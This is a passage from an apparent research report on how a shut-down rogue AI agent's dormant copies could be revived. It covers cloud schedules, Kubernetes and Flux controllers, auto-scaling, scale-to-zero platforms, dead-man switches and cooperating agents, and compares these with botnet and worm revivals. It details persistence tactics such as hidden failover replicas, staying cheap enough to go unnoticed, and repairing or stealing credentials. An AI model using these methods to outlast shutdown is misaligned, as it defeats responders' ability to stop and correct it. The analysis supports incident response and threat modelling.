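| The harness gives the model a task | Nothing beyond the boot | The harness needs its own start-up task and a stored prompt |

The schedule doesn't complete any of the six links. It sets when they can be completed, and the start-up tasks carry out much of the rest of the process. Of the remaining links, loading is probably the least likely to fail, because a machine that is off receives no updates. There is also enough time. Google Cloud may start the machine up to 15 minutes late, and reading 119 gigabytes from a cloud disk at half a gigabyte a second takes about 4 minutes, which leaves more than five and a half hours for work.

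Hardware is much less certain to be available. When a customer stops a cloud machine, the provider can normally rent its GPUs to someone else, so the machine needs free ones at the next start. Google Cloud doesn't guarantee that there will be any, and a customer can't schedule a reservation automatically. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* also lists a lack of free capacity as a reason a stopped machine may fail to restart, and it lists launch failures in accounts that have reached their limit on running machines. AWS suggests waiting a few minutes and trying again, but a simple monthly schedule makes only one attempt a month.

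Even so, a shortage mostly causes delay. If suitable GPUs were free on only one attempt in ten, and the attempts were independent, a monthly job would have a 72% chance of starting at least once in a year (1 − 0.9^12). A daily job would have a 96% chance within 30 days. An account limit that rules out GPU machines is a firmer obstacle, since every attempt would fail until someone raised the limit.

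How the machine is paid for depends on whose account it is in. If the two GPUs together cost $6 an hour and a 200-gigabyte disk costs $20 a month, running the machine for six hours a month costs $36, for a total of $56 a month, or $672 a year. In a company account that spends $50,000 a month, this is about 0.1% of the bill, and the company would probably pay it automatically until somebody asked what the machine was for. A rogue agent with its own account would have to keep it funded. If a payment failed, the provider might first refuse to start the machine and later delete the disk, including the copy stored on it.

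A cron job on a GPU server that the company owns would avoid both the rental bill and the search for free cloud hardware. But the company's own models might be using the GPUs when the job runs at three in the morning, and cron would not run it again until the following month.

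## Restart policies, controllers and auto-scaling

Cron starts a program at a set time and doesn't check whether it keeps running. Companies that run online services need a crashed service to come back within seconds at any hour, so they use software that monitors what is running and starts whatever is missing. This software usually can't tell a crash from a deliberate shutdown unless somebody has changed its settings to reflect the shutdown, so it may restart a rogue agent that a responder has just stopped.

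### Restart policies

A restart policy is a setting that determines what happens when a program exits. A supervisor, another program on the same machine, monitors the program and restarts it if the policy allows. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across a group of machines (a cluster), restarts containers after any exit by default. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* lists two alternatives: restarting only after an error, and never restarting. An agent that finished its task and exited normally would restart under the default policy but not under the errors-only one.

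The supervisor restarts a crashed program immediately the first time. If the program keeps failing, the supervisor waits 10 seconds before the next restart, then 20, then 40, up to five minutes. The delay resets once the program has run for ten minutes without a problem. Suppose a model server fails instantly each time because another model fills the GPU's memory. The supervisor would make 16 attempts in the first hour and about 12 an hour after that. Once the GPU became free, the server would start loading its model within five minutes. Kubernetes' *KEP-4603*, a design proposal, would cut the longest delay to one minute.

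AI training is one reason these restarts are being made faster. Kubernetes (2025) lists it as a use for its newer, more detailed restart rules, because long training jobs inevitably fail now and then, and restarting on the same machine avoids having to find another.

Most such restarts don't involve a dormant copy, because the program is down for only a few seconds or minutes. Docker, a program that runs containers on a single machine, has a policy that can restart a container after much longer. According to Docker's *Start containers automatically*, a container with the "always" policy stays off after a person stops it, but only until Docker's background service restarts, which normally happens when the machine reboots. An administrator might stop a rogue agent's model on Tuesday, and an automatic security update might reboot the server on Saturday night and bring the model back.

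Docker also offers an "unless-stopped" policy, under which the container would stay off after the reboot, and by default it does not restart containers at all. Whether the model returns on Saturday therefore depends on the policy somebody chose when setting up the container, possibly years earlier. Even a policy of never restarting is not completely reliable. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a supervisor can lose its records, for example when it restarts, and may then rerun a container that should have stayed stopped.

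A restart policy of this kind works on only one machine. If responders wipe that machine or it breaks down, the supervisor is lost too.

### How a controller replaces a missing copy

A controller continually compares what is running with a written description of what should be running, and corrects any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens it to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring it closer to the setting. A Kubernetes cluster has many controllers, each responsible for one kind of thing, and operators can set up the cluster so that if one controller fails, another part of the system takes over its work.

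Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* documents the controller that maintains a fixed number of identical copies of a service, and includes a configuration that specifies three copies of a small web application. Suppose a company uses a similar configuration for a model server, and an operator becomes suspicious of one of the three copies and terminates it.

1. The controller reads the description, which asks for three copies.
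2. It counts the running copies that carry the service's label and finds two.
3. It requests a new copy based on a template in the description. The template names the container image, the stored package from which every copy starts.
4. Another part of Kubernetes picks a machine with enough free GPUs, and the supervisor on that machine fetches the image and starts it.
5. The model server loads the weights and begins to answer requests. The controller now counts three copies and makes no further change until the number differs again.

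The controller replaces copies that are "deleted or terminated for any reason", whether a machine failed or an operator decided that the copy was dangerous. Isolating a copy also triggers a replacement. An investigator can take one out of service for examination by changing its label, but the controller then counts only two and starts another. This leaves four copies running, including the one under examination.

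The replacement may differ from the copy it replaces, because it starts from the image and Kubernetes deletes a copy's temporary storage along with the copy. If the agent misbehaved because of its weights, the problem returns. If the cause was in its memory files, such as instructions it picked up from a malicious web page, the replacement may behave normally, unless the agent kept those files on permanent storage. A restart on the same machine is riskier in the second case because the attached storage survives it.

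Deleting the description stops the replacements, since the controller has nothing left to compare the cluster with. By default, Kubernetes also deletes the copies that belonged to the description. An operator can choose to leave them running, but no controller will then replace any that are later deleted. The description that specifies three copies is normally created and updated by a higher-level one, called a Deployment. If an operator deletes only the lower one, the Deployment's controller creates it again, so the operator has to delete the Deployment.

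### A second controller that restores the description

Many companies keep the master versions of these descriptions outside the cluster in Git, a system that stores files along with their history. A second controller, commonly Flux, then updates the cluster's descriptions to match the ones in Git. In the main example in Flux's *Kustomization* documentation, Flux checks for differences every ten minutes. The documentation gives 60 seconds as the minimum, uses 15 minutes in another example, and describes the interval as how often the user wants to undo manual changes.

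Suppose the operator suspects one copy of the model and deletes the model server's Deployment at 2.00. All three copies shut down, and the model no longer appears in a list of running processes. By 2.10, Flux has compared the cluster with Git, found the Deployment missing and created it again. The Deployment specifies three copies and none are running, so the lower-level controllers start three new ones with the same weights, without any person deciding to start them.

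Setting the number of copies to zero also fails, because Flux changes it back to three. Since August 2026, however, users have been able to exclude individual settings from these corrections. If a company has excluded the number of copies, the operator's zero stays.

Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes an incident in which two controllers repeatedly undid each other's work. The configuration in Git set the number of copies of a service much higher than an auto-scaler did. Each time Flux raised the number, the extra copies did not fit on the cluster, so a third controller added a machine. The auto-scaler then removed the copies, and the third controller removed the idle machine. This cycle repeated at every interval until it became a serious incident. No rogue software was involved, but ordinary automation started copies of a service, and added a machine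 to run them, without a person requesting either.

Deleting Flux's own instructions might not help either. According to a reply in *Delete behaviour*, a discussion among Flux users on GitHub, Flux can't re-create a deleted top-level instruction, but it will re-create one that another instruction created. A lasting deletion has to be made in Git. Flux then removes the running copies too if pruning is on, but otherwise they keep running.

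Operators can also suspend Flux, which GitLab's *Incident Response* recommends when Flux might undo an emergency fix. The same instructions include turning it back on after the incident. If nobody has corrected the files in Git by then, Flux will restore the service when everyone believes the problem is over. Gruetzemacher expects that disabled rogue agents could restart as containment measures relax, and this is one ordinary way it could happen.

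Argo CD does much the same job as Flux, but by default it does not revert changes made directly in the cluster. Users can turn on "self-healing" to make it do so. Without that setting, the operator's deletion would probably last until someone changed the files in Git, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

### Machines rebuilt from a stored image

Cloud providers apply the same loop to whole machines. An auto-scaling group on AWS has a target number of machines and a launch template, which specifies the disk image for new ones. AWS's *Health checks for instances in an Auto Scaling group* explains that the service monitors each machine and replaces any that become unhealthy or that a user has terminated by hand.

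"Healthy" here mainly means that the machine is working and responding. A machine running a rogue agent would pass such a test if it answered requests promptly, but it might fail once a responder tried to isolate it. If the group checks health over the network and the responder cuts the machine's connection, the group will treat the machine as broken. AWS says that its auto-scaling service usually terminates a machine within a few minutes of a failed check. The responder could lose the evidence on that machine, and its replacement could run the same model. Suspending the health checks prevents this, but AWS warns that the suspension affects every machine in the group until someone resumes the checks.

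The replacement runs whatever start-up tasks its image contains, as a machine restored from a snapshot does. It doesn't depend on the old machine, so wiping the old disk doesn't stop those tasks from running. The agent loses anything it saved on that disk but keeps any weights and prompt stored in the image.

### Redeployment after a clean-up

These mechanisms could restart a rogue agent by accident if an organisation cleans its machines but not the image they came from. Suppose an engineer saved a new image of a model-serving machine in March, after a rogue agent had installed itself there. In May, responders find the agent and terminate every affected machine. The auto-scaling group, which the owners set up to keep their service available, launches replacements from the March image, and their start-up tasks start the agent again.

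Making a clean image isn't enough to prevent this. According to AWS's *Replace the instances in your Auto Scaling group*, a new image reaches the group through a new launch template. If nobody updates the group, the next replacement may still come from the March image.

AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised EC2 AMI*, which covers malware in machine images, tells customers to suspend any automated restore jobs that might use an affected backup. AWS's *Response to malware events* includes among its options rebuilding from a clean image and restoring an earlier backup, though an earlier backup is safe only if it predates the break-in. It also stresses that responders should find out how the malware arrived before they restore service.

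Documented incidents of this exact sequence are hard to find, even for ordinary malware. This is only weak evidence that the sequence is rare, because an organisation that reinfects itself has little reason to publish the details and may never identify the image as the cause.

In the best-documented related case, intruders set up the automation themselves. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes intruders who, from November 2025, used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency in customers' accounts. They had miners running within ten minutes of gaining access. They created 14 auto-scaling groups, each with a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. Meeting every target would have meant running 280 machines, if the accounts allowed that many. Some of the groups were set to launch GPU machines, including types that can run large models. The intruders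 also created container services, with a target of ten running copies in AWS's example, and turned on a protection setting that responders had to switch off before they could delete the machines.

The intruders used the groups mainly to obtain computing power, and AWS's account contains no evidence that a victim's own automation redeployed the miners after a clean-up. But an auto-scaling group replaces terminated machines no matter who created it, so a responder who terminated the 20 machines in one group without deleting the group could expect it to launch 20 more.

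The container image that the intruders used had over 100,000 downloads on Docker Hub, a public site for sharing images, and is no longer available there. Its removal should stop new machines from fetching the miner where the intruders' services are still active. A rogue agent that relied on one public image would have the same weakness.

An old image brings back the rogue AI only if it contains the AI's weights or fetches them from a place that responders overlooked. A 119-gigabyte model would make an image unwieldy, so many organisations keep weights in separate storage and have each new machine fetch them at start-up. If responders have replaced the weights in that storage, even the March image would load the clean model, though other software in the image might still be harmful. If they have deleted the weights, the server would fail to load a model and the supervisor would keep retrying.

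This kind of accident is therefore most plausible when an organisation's own deployed agent goes rogue, because the organisation's automation already has the descriptions and images needed to run it. It is much less likely when an agent has hidden a copy of itself on an unrelated company's disk.

### Scale to zero and the cold start

Ordinary auto-scaling changes the number of copies with demand but keeps at least one running. An example in Kubernetes' ReplicaSet documentation keeps between three and ten copies, with a target of 50% processor use. Some services can instead scale to zero, which suits large models that people need only occasionally, since an idle GPU costs as much to rent as a busy one.

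When the next request arrives, the platform finds no running copy and starts one, though it may have to obtain a GPU machine first. The new copy then fetches the weights from storage, loads them into GPU memory and prepares the model to run. Engineers call this a cold start. Suppose it takes two minutes to obtain and boot a machine, a minute and a half to fetch 119 gigabytes at 10 gigabits a second, and a minute to load and prepare the model. The first answer would begin about four and a half minutes after the request, and later requests would avoid nearly all of that delay.

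Scaling up from zero is the ordinary use of automation that comes closest to starting a dormant copy with no person involved. A single message causes the platform to load weights that may have been idle for months. The platform does this by design, many times a day across its customers, so the copy's return would look like normal operation.

A person often sends the message, for example by typing a question into an app, but programs can send it too. A monitoring program may test the service's address every few minutes, or a nightly job may send it documents to summarise. If the address is public, a web crawler may find it. A message queue may deliver a request that has been waiting since before the shutdown, and another AI agent may have the service in its list of tools. None of these senders has to check whether the model was off or is rogue. A service that requires a valid key rejects crawlers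 and other outsiders, but an old internal program may still have a key.

The sender may not receive an answer. Many programs abandon a request after 30 or 60 seconds, well before the cold start in the example would finish. Some platforms hold the request until the model is ready, while others return an error and start the model anyway. On many platforms, the model continues loading after the sender gives up, and then waits.

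In this case the trigger can also supply the last link in the restart chain, because a request to a model normally contains text. But as with the nightly test pipeline, that text is the sender's question, not the rogue agent's old task. If the service is a complete agent, whose harness starts with the model and reads its stored prompt and memory files, any request might be enough for the agent to resume its previous work. A monitoring program that only checks whether the address responds might load the model without giving it any text.

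A platform can start a rogue agent's copy in response to a request only if somebody has already set the copy up as a service. That could be the company that originally deployed the agent, or the agent itself if it had access to a cloud account. Once responders delete the service from the platform, a request to its old address won't start the copy, even if the weights are still in storage.

### What controllers leave alone

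A controller restores only what is specified in its description, so it keeps a known service running but doesn't search disks for forgotten weights. A complete set of model files could remain on a storage system next to a busy Kubernetes cluster for ten years without any controller loading it.

The ReplicaSet controller does look for copies that it didn't create, but only among those already running. It adopts any copy that carries its service's label and has no controller of its own, and counts it towards the total. An agent would gain little by starting its own container with that label. If the service already had its target number of copies, the controller would terminate the new one as surplus. If the service had fewer, the controller would keep the new copy, but if that copy were later killed, the controller would build its replacement from the official template.

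A description can refer to a copy indirectly, though. It may specify an inference server that loads everything in a folder, as Triton does by default, so restoring the server also loads any weights somebody has put there. An image label such as "latest" refers to whatever image currently has that label, so a person or agent who can replace the stored image can change what the controller starts next. Flux lets users prevent this by specifying an image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents.

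Hardware limits also apply, but controllers handle shortages better than a monthly schedule does. In Kubernetes, a new copy that doesn't fit on any machine stays pending, and the system places it when suitable GPUs become free. If the cluster can rent more machines, as in the Flux incident, another controller may rent them automatically.

Account quotas are harder to overcome, and new accounts often have little or no allowance for large GPU machines. The cryptocurrency miners checked the quotas before creating anything. After their auto-scaling groups had used as much of the quotas as they could, the miners launched more machines directly to use the rest. A group's maximum can be set to 999 machines, but the provider will supply only as many as the quota allows.

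Cost limits how long a copy can go unnoticed. The table uses the earlier price of $6 an hour for two GPUs and assumes the scale-to-zero platform shuts a model down after 15 idle minutes. Its figures include loading time but not storage.

| Arrangement | Machine hours a month | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies that a controller keeps running | 2,190 | $13,140 |
| One copy that a controller keeps running | 730 | $4,380 |
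| Scaled to zero, one request every ten minutes | 730 | $4,380 |
| Scaled to zero, one request an hour | About 237 | About $1,420 |
| Scaled to zero, one request a day | About 10 | About $60 |

If a request arrives every ten minutes, the model never shuts down, so a frequent monitoring check can cancel the whole saving. At the company in the earlier example, which spends $50,000 a month on cloud services, three copies running all the time would account for about a quarter of the bill, and somebody would probably ask about them. A copy that wakes once a day would add about 0.1%.

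## Dead-man switches and other running agents

A dead-man switch is a trigger that fires when an expected signal stops arriving. The name comes from railway controls that brake a train if the driver lets go of a handle. A rogue agent could set one up by having a running copy send regular signals to a monitoring program on another machine. If the signals stopped, the program would start a dormant copy, so shutting down the running copy would cause the restart. Some dead-man switches are meant to deter an opponent by threatening harm, but they are relevant here only because the same mechanism could restart a program.

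### Regular signals and time limits

Ordinary distributed systems, in which many computers work together, use dead-man switches to cope with breakdowns. *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (Chen, Toueg and Aguilera, 2000) describes the common version. One program sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. Another program, the failure detector, starts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer runs out before the next heartbeat, the detector treats the sender as crashed. Another machine can then take over the sender's work, which engineers call failover.

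Kubernetes' *Node Status* gives typical figures. Each machine in a cluster renews a small record, called a lease, every 10 seconds. If the cluster receives no update for 50 seconds (the page also gives 40), it marks the machine's state as unknown and may then remove its work. According to Codemia's *What Actually Happens When a Kubernetes Node Dies*, older versions wait another five minutes before removing anything. With that delay, if a machine lost power at noon, its services would start on other machines soon after 12.05.

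This can act as an incidental dead-man switch. Suppose a responder disconnects a machine that is running a rogue agent as an ordinary Kubernetes service. The machine's heartbeats stop arriving, and a few minutes later the cluster starts a replacement on another machine. The original may still be running on the disconnected machine, in which case there are now two copies.

Leases can also determine which of several programs is in charge, which Kubernetes' *Leases* calls leader election. The leader keeps renewing its lease, and if it stops, a standby program can take over. The standby is usually already running, so the switch is quick. A dormant copy of an AI model would first have to go through the whole restart chain.

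### False alarms and delay

A missing heartbeat may mean that the sender has crashed, that it is running slowly, or that the network has lost the message. The watcher can't distinguish these cases, so the time limit is a compromise. A short limit causes more false alarms, and a long one delays the response to a real shutdown.

Suppose a running copy sends a signal every hour, and each signal has an independent 1% chance of not arriving. The chance that any given three signals in a row fail to arrive is one in a million (0.01³). Such a run could begin at almost any of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a switch that fires after three misses in a row has about a 0.9% chance of a false alarm in a year.

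| Misses in a row before the switch fires | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Delay after a real shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost certain (about 87 expected) | Up to 1 hour |
| 2 | About 58% | 1 to 2 hours |
| 3 | About 0.9% | 2 to 3 hours |
| 4 | About 0.009% | 3 to 4 hours |

Each extra hour of waiting makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer. An online shop can't wait four hours for a replacement server, but a copy that has been dormant for months loses little by waiting another day. On these figures, a switch with a long delay would almost never fire by mistake.

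These figures are too optimistic because real signals tend to fail together. A power cut or a fault at a cloud provider blocks every signal until somebody fixes it. Suppose a three-hour outage occurs once every ten years on average. Such outages add less than 0.004 percentage points to the share of signals that fail, but each one blocks three signals in a row, which raises the yearly chance of a false alarm from 0.9% to about 10%. Engineers have long recognised this problem. *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts* (2003), for example, deals with networks that lose messages in groups.

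Waiting a week would avoid most false alarms from outages. It would not help if a university switched off a laboratory's computers for the whole Christmas holiday, or if the account that sent the signals was suspended over an unpaid bill. A longer limit would also give responders more time to find the watcher after they had stopped the running copy.

Shared outages affect watchers too. If a watcher's own internet connection fails, it stops receiving signals from every copy it monitors, even though they may all be running normally. If a hundred watchers rely on signals from one machine, a single fault there can set off all hundred at once.

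A detector's overall accuracy can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues compare two detectors that are each right 75% of the time, although one makes four times as many mistakes as the other, but shorter ones. Short mistakes may hardly matter on a screen that shows which machines are working. The number of mistakes matters more for a switch that starts a large model, because each one can begin a restart. The watcher could cancel the restart if the signal returned within seconds, but the machine might already be loading the model by then.

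Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the common design, which restarts the timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If a heartbeat arrives unusually early, the next one is more likely to miss its deadline. The alarm is also delayed if the sender crashes and its last heartbeat arrives very late. Their improved version calculates each deadline from the sending schedule instead, so the longest possible delay between a crash and the alarm depends only on the interval between heartbeats and the allowance for lateness. With hourly heartbeats, a few seconds make little difference, so the improvement matters mainly to systems that must respond quickly.

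A false alarm, which restarts a hidden copy while the original is still running, can be worse for the agent than a slow response. The agent gains little from a second copy, and the restart produces GPU activity and a new server process, whereas weights on a disk attract little attention. An investigator who notices the second copy may find its weights, prompt and memory files, along with the watcher that started it. The watcher's records may show where the original's signals came from, which could expose the original as well.

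### Malware that reacts to being cut off

Microsoft's *Insights from one year of tracking a polymorphic threat* (2019) describes malware that restored itself when part of it stopped. Dexphot, which Microsoft first detected in October 2018, mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. It ran two monitoring programs alongside the miner, so that one would still be running if the other was stopped. Each monitor checked all three processes, and if any stopped, the monitors ended the rest and reinfected the computer with files downloaded from the internet.

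As a further safeguard, Dexphot scheduled tasks that updated it after every reboot and every 90 or 110 minutes while the computer was on. Microsoft eventually released a tool that removed the leftover components so they could not reinfect the computer.

Dexphot's monitors checked processes directly instead of waiting for a message, so they were more like a supervisor that restarts crashed programs than a strict dead-man switch. They also had to be running on the infected computer. A similar arrangement could restart an AI model, most plausibly from weights still on the disk.

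A better-known example is Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It stole login tokens, used them to add itself to more packages, and stored stolen data in public GitHub repositories. For the November 2025 version, Unit 42 (2025) counted more than 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 users.

GitLab (2025) found what it called a dead man's switch in this version of the worm. If the worm lost access to both GitHub and npm, it would try to delete the user's files and overwrite them to prevent recovery. Datadog Security Labs describes the same behaviour. The switch was built to destroy data and did not revive anything. GitLab analysed the code and did not report a confirmed case of the switch wiping a machine.

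The switch was a deterrent to takedowns. GitLab warned that thousands of infected machines could delete their users' files at once if GitHub removed the worm's repositories or npm cancelled the stolen tokens in bulk. Only the switch's trigger is evidence about restarts. It shows that criminals have put a test for lost access into malware that spread widely, and a program that can run a delete command after such a test could run a start command instead.

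The worm's method of replacing credentials is more relevant to dormant copies. If an infected machine had no GitHub token with the access the worm needed, the worm searched the public repositories for tokens stolen from other victims and used one that still worked. Cancelling one token might therefore not cut that machine off. The same method would replace expired credentials in the restart chain, and the worm carried it out with only a fixed set of instructions.

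According to Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0*, more than 90% of the worm's longest-lasting infections came from one malicious extension for code editors. The extension's public registry withdrew version 1.0.1 on 26 November and went back to 1.0.0. Editors that already had 1.0.1 treated it as up to date and kept running it. Wiz reported the problem to the extension's developers on 23 December.

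Later variants monitored a single stolen token. Akamai describes a version from May 2026 in which a background program wiped the user's home directory if somebody cancelled the token. *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* is Infinum's account of dealing with it. The program checked the token every 60 seconds, so cancelling it, the usual first response to a theft, would have deleted a developer's files.

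In August 2026 another variant reached more than 400 npm packages. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, explains that the variant's switch fires when GitHub explicitly rejects the token, so a network outage doesn't set it off. This avoids the main cause of false alarms, but it also lets responders safely disconnect the machine, then remove the switch, and only then cancel the token. A restart switch would involve the same choice of trigger. Isolating a machine could set off a switch that fired when it lost contact, but not one that needed an explicit rejection.

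The August variant's action is uncertain because the attacker supplies the instructions remotely and can change them. Marinho says they might destroy data, reinstall the malware or do nothing, while Microsoft calls them destructive in its own analysis. If they reinstalled the malware, this would be a true dead-man switch that revived something. The switch would still be short-lived, because it fires only once and removes itself after 24 hours.

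### Backup copies that wait for the others to fail

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* applies the idea directly to rogue agents. It catalogues methods that such agents might use, and is modelled on MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. One entry, "Dormant Failover Replicas", describes a decentralised network of hidden backup instances that activate only when the primary ones go down. The matrix's author, who works in computer security, labels the entry "Proposed", meaning that the author suggested it as a possibility, rather than "Theoretical", the label for ideas that other researchers have already put forward. The entry lists its evidence as "None yet".

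The entry is therefore a brief hypothesis. It doesn't explain how the backups would detect that the primary instances had gone down, which would require a running monitoring process.

More backups would make the network harder to destroy but easier to discover. Suppose each backup has its own watcher, each watcher has the 0.9% yearly chance of a false alarm calculated earlier, and the watchers fail independently. The chance that at least one backup starts by mistake within a year is then about 8% with 10 backups and about 58% with 100. Shared outages would make simultaneous false alarms more likely.

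A real shutdown could cause a similar problem. If all 100 watchers noticed it, they might start 100 large models within an hour, which would be expensive and conspicuous. Ordinary systems avoid this by using a lease to pick one replacement. To do the same, the watchers would need a shared place to record the lease, and responders who found that place could use it to locate or disable the network.

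The matrix also rates the ability to control software across many machines, which such a network would probably need. It reports success rates near zero for AI agents that tried to build this kind of control system by themselves. These ratings may be out of date, because many of the underlying tests are more than a year old and the author expects current models to do considerably better.

### Another agent as the trigger

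A running AI agent can restart a dormant copy without a prepared switch. In the simplest case, the running agent is a surviving copy of the same rogue agent. Suppose responders stop nine of ten copies, and the tenth has a list of machines where weights are stored. It can log in to one of them and start the inference server. Botnets can recover in a similar way. The Mirai malware attacked cameras and routers, and devices still infected with it could reinfect ones that their owners had rebooted.

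A surviving copy could also send its weights to a new machine, so it doesn't strictly need dormant copies. Restarting a dormant copy mainly saves the time a transfer would take and is less likely to fail, since the software on the old machine may still be set up correctly.

The restarting agent could instead be a different model that cooperates with the rogue one. A small model might run on an ordinary computer and start a much larger one when suitable GPUs became free. An agent on a hosted model could do the same without any GPU of its own. If it used 2,000 tokens an hour to check on the running copies, it would use about 17.5 million tokens a year, which would cost about $35 at $2 per million. Cost would hardly be an obstacle, but the agent would depend on a provider that could see its requests and close its account.

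The hardest case to predict is an unrelated agent that finds a model file and runs it while doing its own task. A company might ask an agent to test all the models on a server, or to summarise documents using whatever model is available locally. The agent could choose the rogue weights because they were the largest compatible model on the disk. This restart would be unattended, because the person who assigned the task did not choose to run that copy.

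Such an agent would usually restart only the model and supply its own prompt, leaving the rogue agent's old task and memory files unused, as a nightly test pipeline would. The risk would be greater if the harness was stored in the same folder and the unrelated agent ran the harness's start-up script. Shkolnikov notes that agents can influence one another indirectly through files, code and plans left in a shared environment. Instructions left beside the weights could influence a later agent in this way if it treated them as part of its task.

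The August 2026 worm is a partial parallel. It added configuration files for Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, a code editor, to software repositories. According to Microsoft, later activity in either program could restart the malware after the original installation had finished. Marinho points out that an AI coding agent could trigger it just by opening the repository's folder. The malware was ordinary software and contained no AI weights. The agent also did not decide to run it, because its harness followed the configuration file automatically.

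When many agents use the same storage, a mistake that is very unlikely in any one session can become plausible over time. Suppose agents on a company's server run 50 sessions a day, and each session has a one-in-100,000 chance (an invented figure) of starting a stray copy. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 17%. The true rate would depend heavily on what the agents were doing and which folders they could read. An agent might also recognise that a file was suspicious and report it, which would make the copy easier to find.

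### Repairing the restart chain

An agent's main advantage over a fixed rule is that it can respond to problems nobody anticipated. Shkolnikov observes that current harnesses use schedules, retries and stopping rules that designers specify in advance and people must revise when conditions change. A scheduled job that calls a missing program will fail the same way every night. An agent can read the error message, find that an update moved the program, and change the command.

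A running agent could also work around failures at other points in the restart chain. If the usual GPU is busy, it might find another machine or load a smaller version of the model. If a graphics driver no longer works with the inference server, it might install a compatible one. If a key has expired, it could try to find, buy or steal another. It can't recover weights that responders have deleted everywhere, unless anyone can download the model again.

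An agent's advantage over a fixed rule should grow with the time a copy has been dormant. Suppose that after two years the copy's credentials have only a 30% chance of working, and each of the other five links in the chain has a 90% chance. If the links are independent, a fixed rule completes the chain about 18% of the time. If an agent can repair half the failures at every link, those chances rise to 65% and 95%, and it completes the chain about 50% of the time. The 50% repair rate is a guess, and the real rate would depend on the agent. In Air and colleagues' tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 at installing a model.

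The disadvantage is that the agent has to be running, or something else has to start it. A cron entry is one line in a file, whereas a small local model may occupy several gigabytes of memory and use the processor heavily whenever it checks for work. An agent on a hosted model leaves less on the machine but sends regular requests to a provider, which both the machine's owner and the provider may record. Agents are also less dependable than schedulers at waiting, as the developers of the coding system Hive found.

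Combining the two would reduce these drawbacks. A small script could watch for missing signals and call an agent only when a restart failed, much as OpenClaw's condition watchers do. The agent might then run for only a few minutes a year and leave little to detect between runs. But the agent's credentials could expire while it was inactive, and a fixed script might be unable to replace them.

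## What the revival of botnets shows

Botnets have returned after takedowns many times, and researchers and police have recorded in detail how it happened. No comparable record exists for rogue AI agents.

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals or spies control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each infected computer, or bot, regularly contacts a control server for instructions and updates. A takedown usually targets those servers, because there are far fewer of them than bots. Police or companies seize the servers, or take over the internet addresses that the bots contact, and redirect the bots to their own server, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole records which machines contact it and gives the botnet's operators no way to reach them. The malware stays on the bots until somebody removes it.

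Three questions help compare these cases with a dormant AI copy. What survived the takedown or clean-up? What event revived the botnet or a single infected machine? Did a person or a machine cause that event?

### Devices that became infected again

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected cameras, routers, printers and other small devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, explains how it spread without needing a person to approve any step. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried 10 username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. If a pair worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai.

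Mirai normally ran only in memory, so rebooting a device removed it. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues infected seven vulnerable devices, rebooted them and found no sign that Mirai was still running. On one device, the malware's file survived on permanent storage as a dormant copy, but nothing started it.

The researchers then reconnected the devices to the internet without changing their passwords, and repeated the test three times. Six of the seven were infected again, in average times ranging from 1 minute 50 seconds for a router to 47 minutes for a storage device. The seventh, a camera, was still clean after 48 hours. It refused all logins for 30 minutes after a failed attempt, and Mirai's constant attempts apparently kept it locked. The infections came from other machines that were still scanning. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity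 agency, therefore advises owners to change the password before they reconnect a rebooted device.

Outside the laboratory, reinfection was much rarer. Çetin and colleagues followed 97 customers of a European internet provider who had been infected with Mirai, and saw only five infected again in the next five months. The provider had cut these customers off from most of the internet until they responded, and many had unplugged a device or changed a password. But most customers in a comparison group, who received no warning, also stayed clean for at least three weeks after their infection disappeared. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation. Automation can reinfect an exposed device within minutes, but the laboratory times don't show how often this happens in homes.

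VPNFilter relied on software already on the device to recover from a reboot. Cisco Talos (2018), a security research group, estimated that the malware had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices in at least 54 countries. Its main program collected data and, in some versions, could permanently disable the device. A reboot removed that program but not a small loader, which had added itself to the device's job scheduler and was designed to download the main program again. The loader looked for the download server's address through an image-sharing site, then through a backup internet domain. If both failed, it waited for a particular network message from the operators.

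In May 2018 the FBI took over the backup domain and urged owners to reboot their devices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Disrupt Advanced Persistent Threat 28 Botnet*, the reboot would temporarily remove the main program and make the loader call out for instructions. The malware's restart mechanism would then contact the seized domain, revealing the addresses of infected devices to the FBI.

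### Machines that kept asking for instructions

Conficker was a worm that spread between Windows computers from November 2008. Each day, every bot calculated the same list of 250 new domain names and tried to contact them, so the worm did not depend on a fixed server address. The operators needed to register only one of those names to reach their bots, while defenders had to block or register all 250, or 91,250 over a year.

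A group of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, formed in January 2009 to do this. It was mostly successful, but *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that small errors on two occasions in March let the operators reach some of the bots. The operators installed a new version that generated 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. If defenders missed one name in every 100,000, they would make about one mistake a year with 250 names a day, but one every two days with 50,000.

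On 9 April the operators used the botnet to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Close to a million people bought it. The bots had kept checking for instructions, which gave the operators a way to regain access, but the operators had to notice this and supply the new software.

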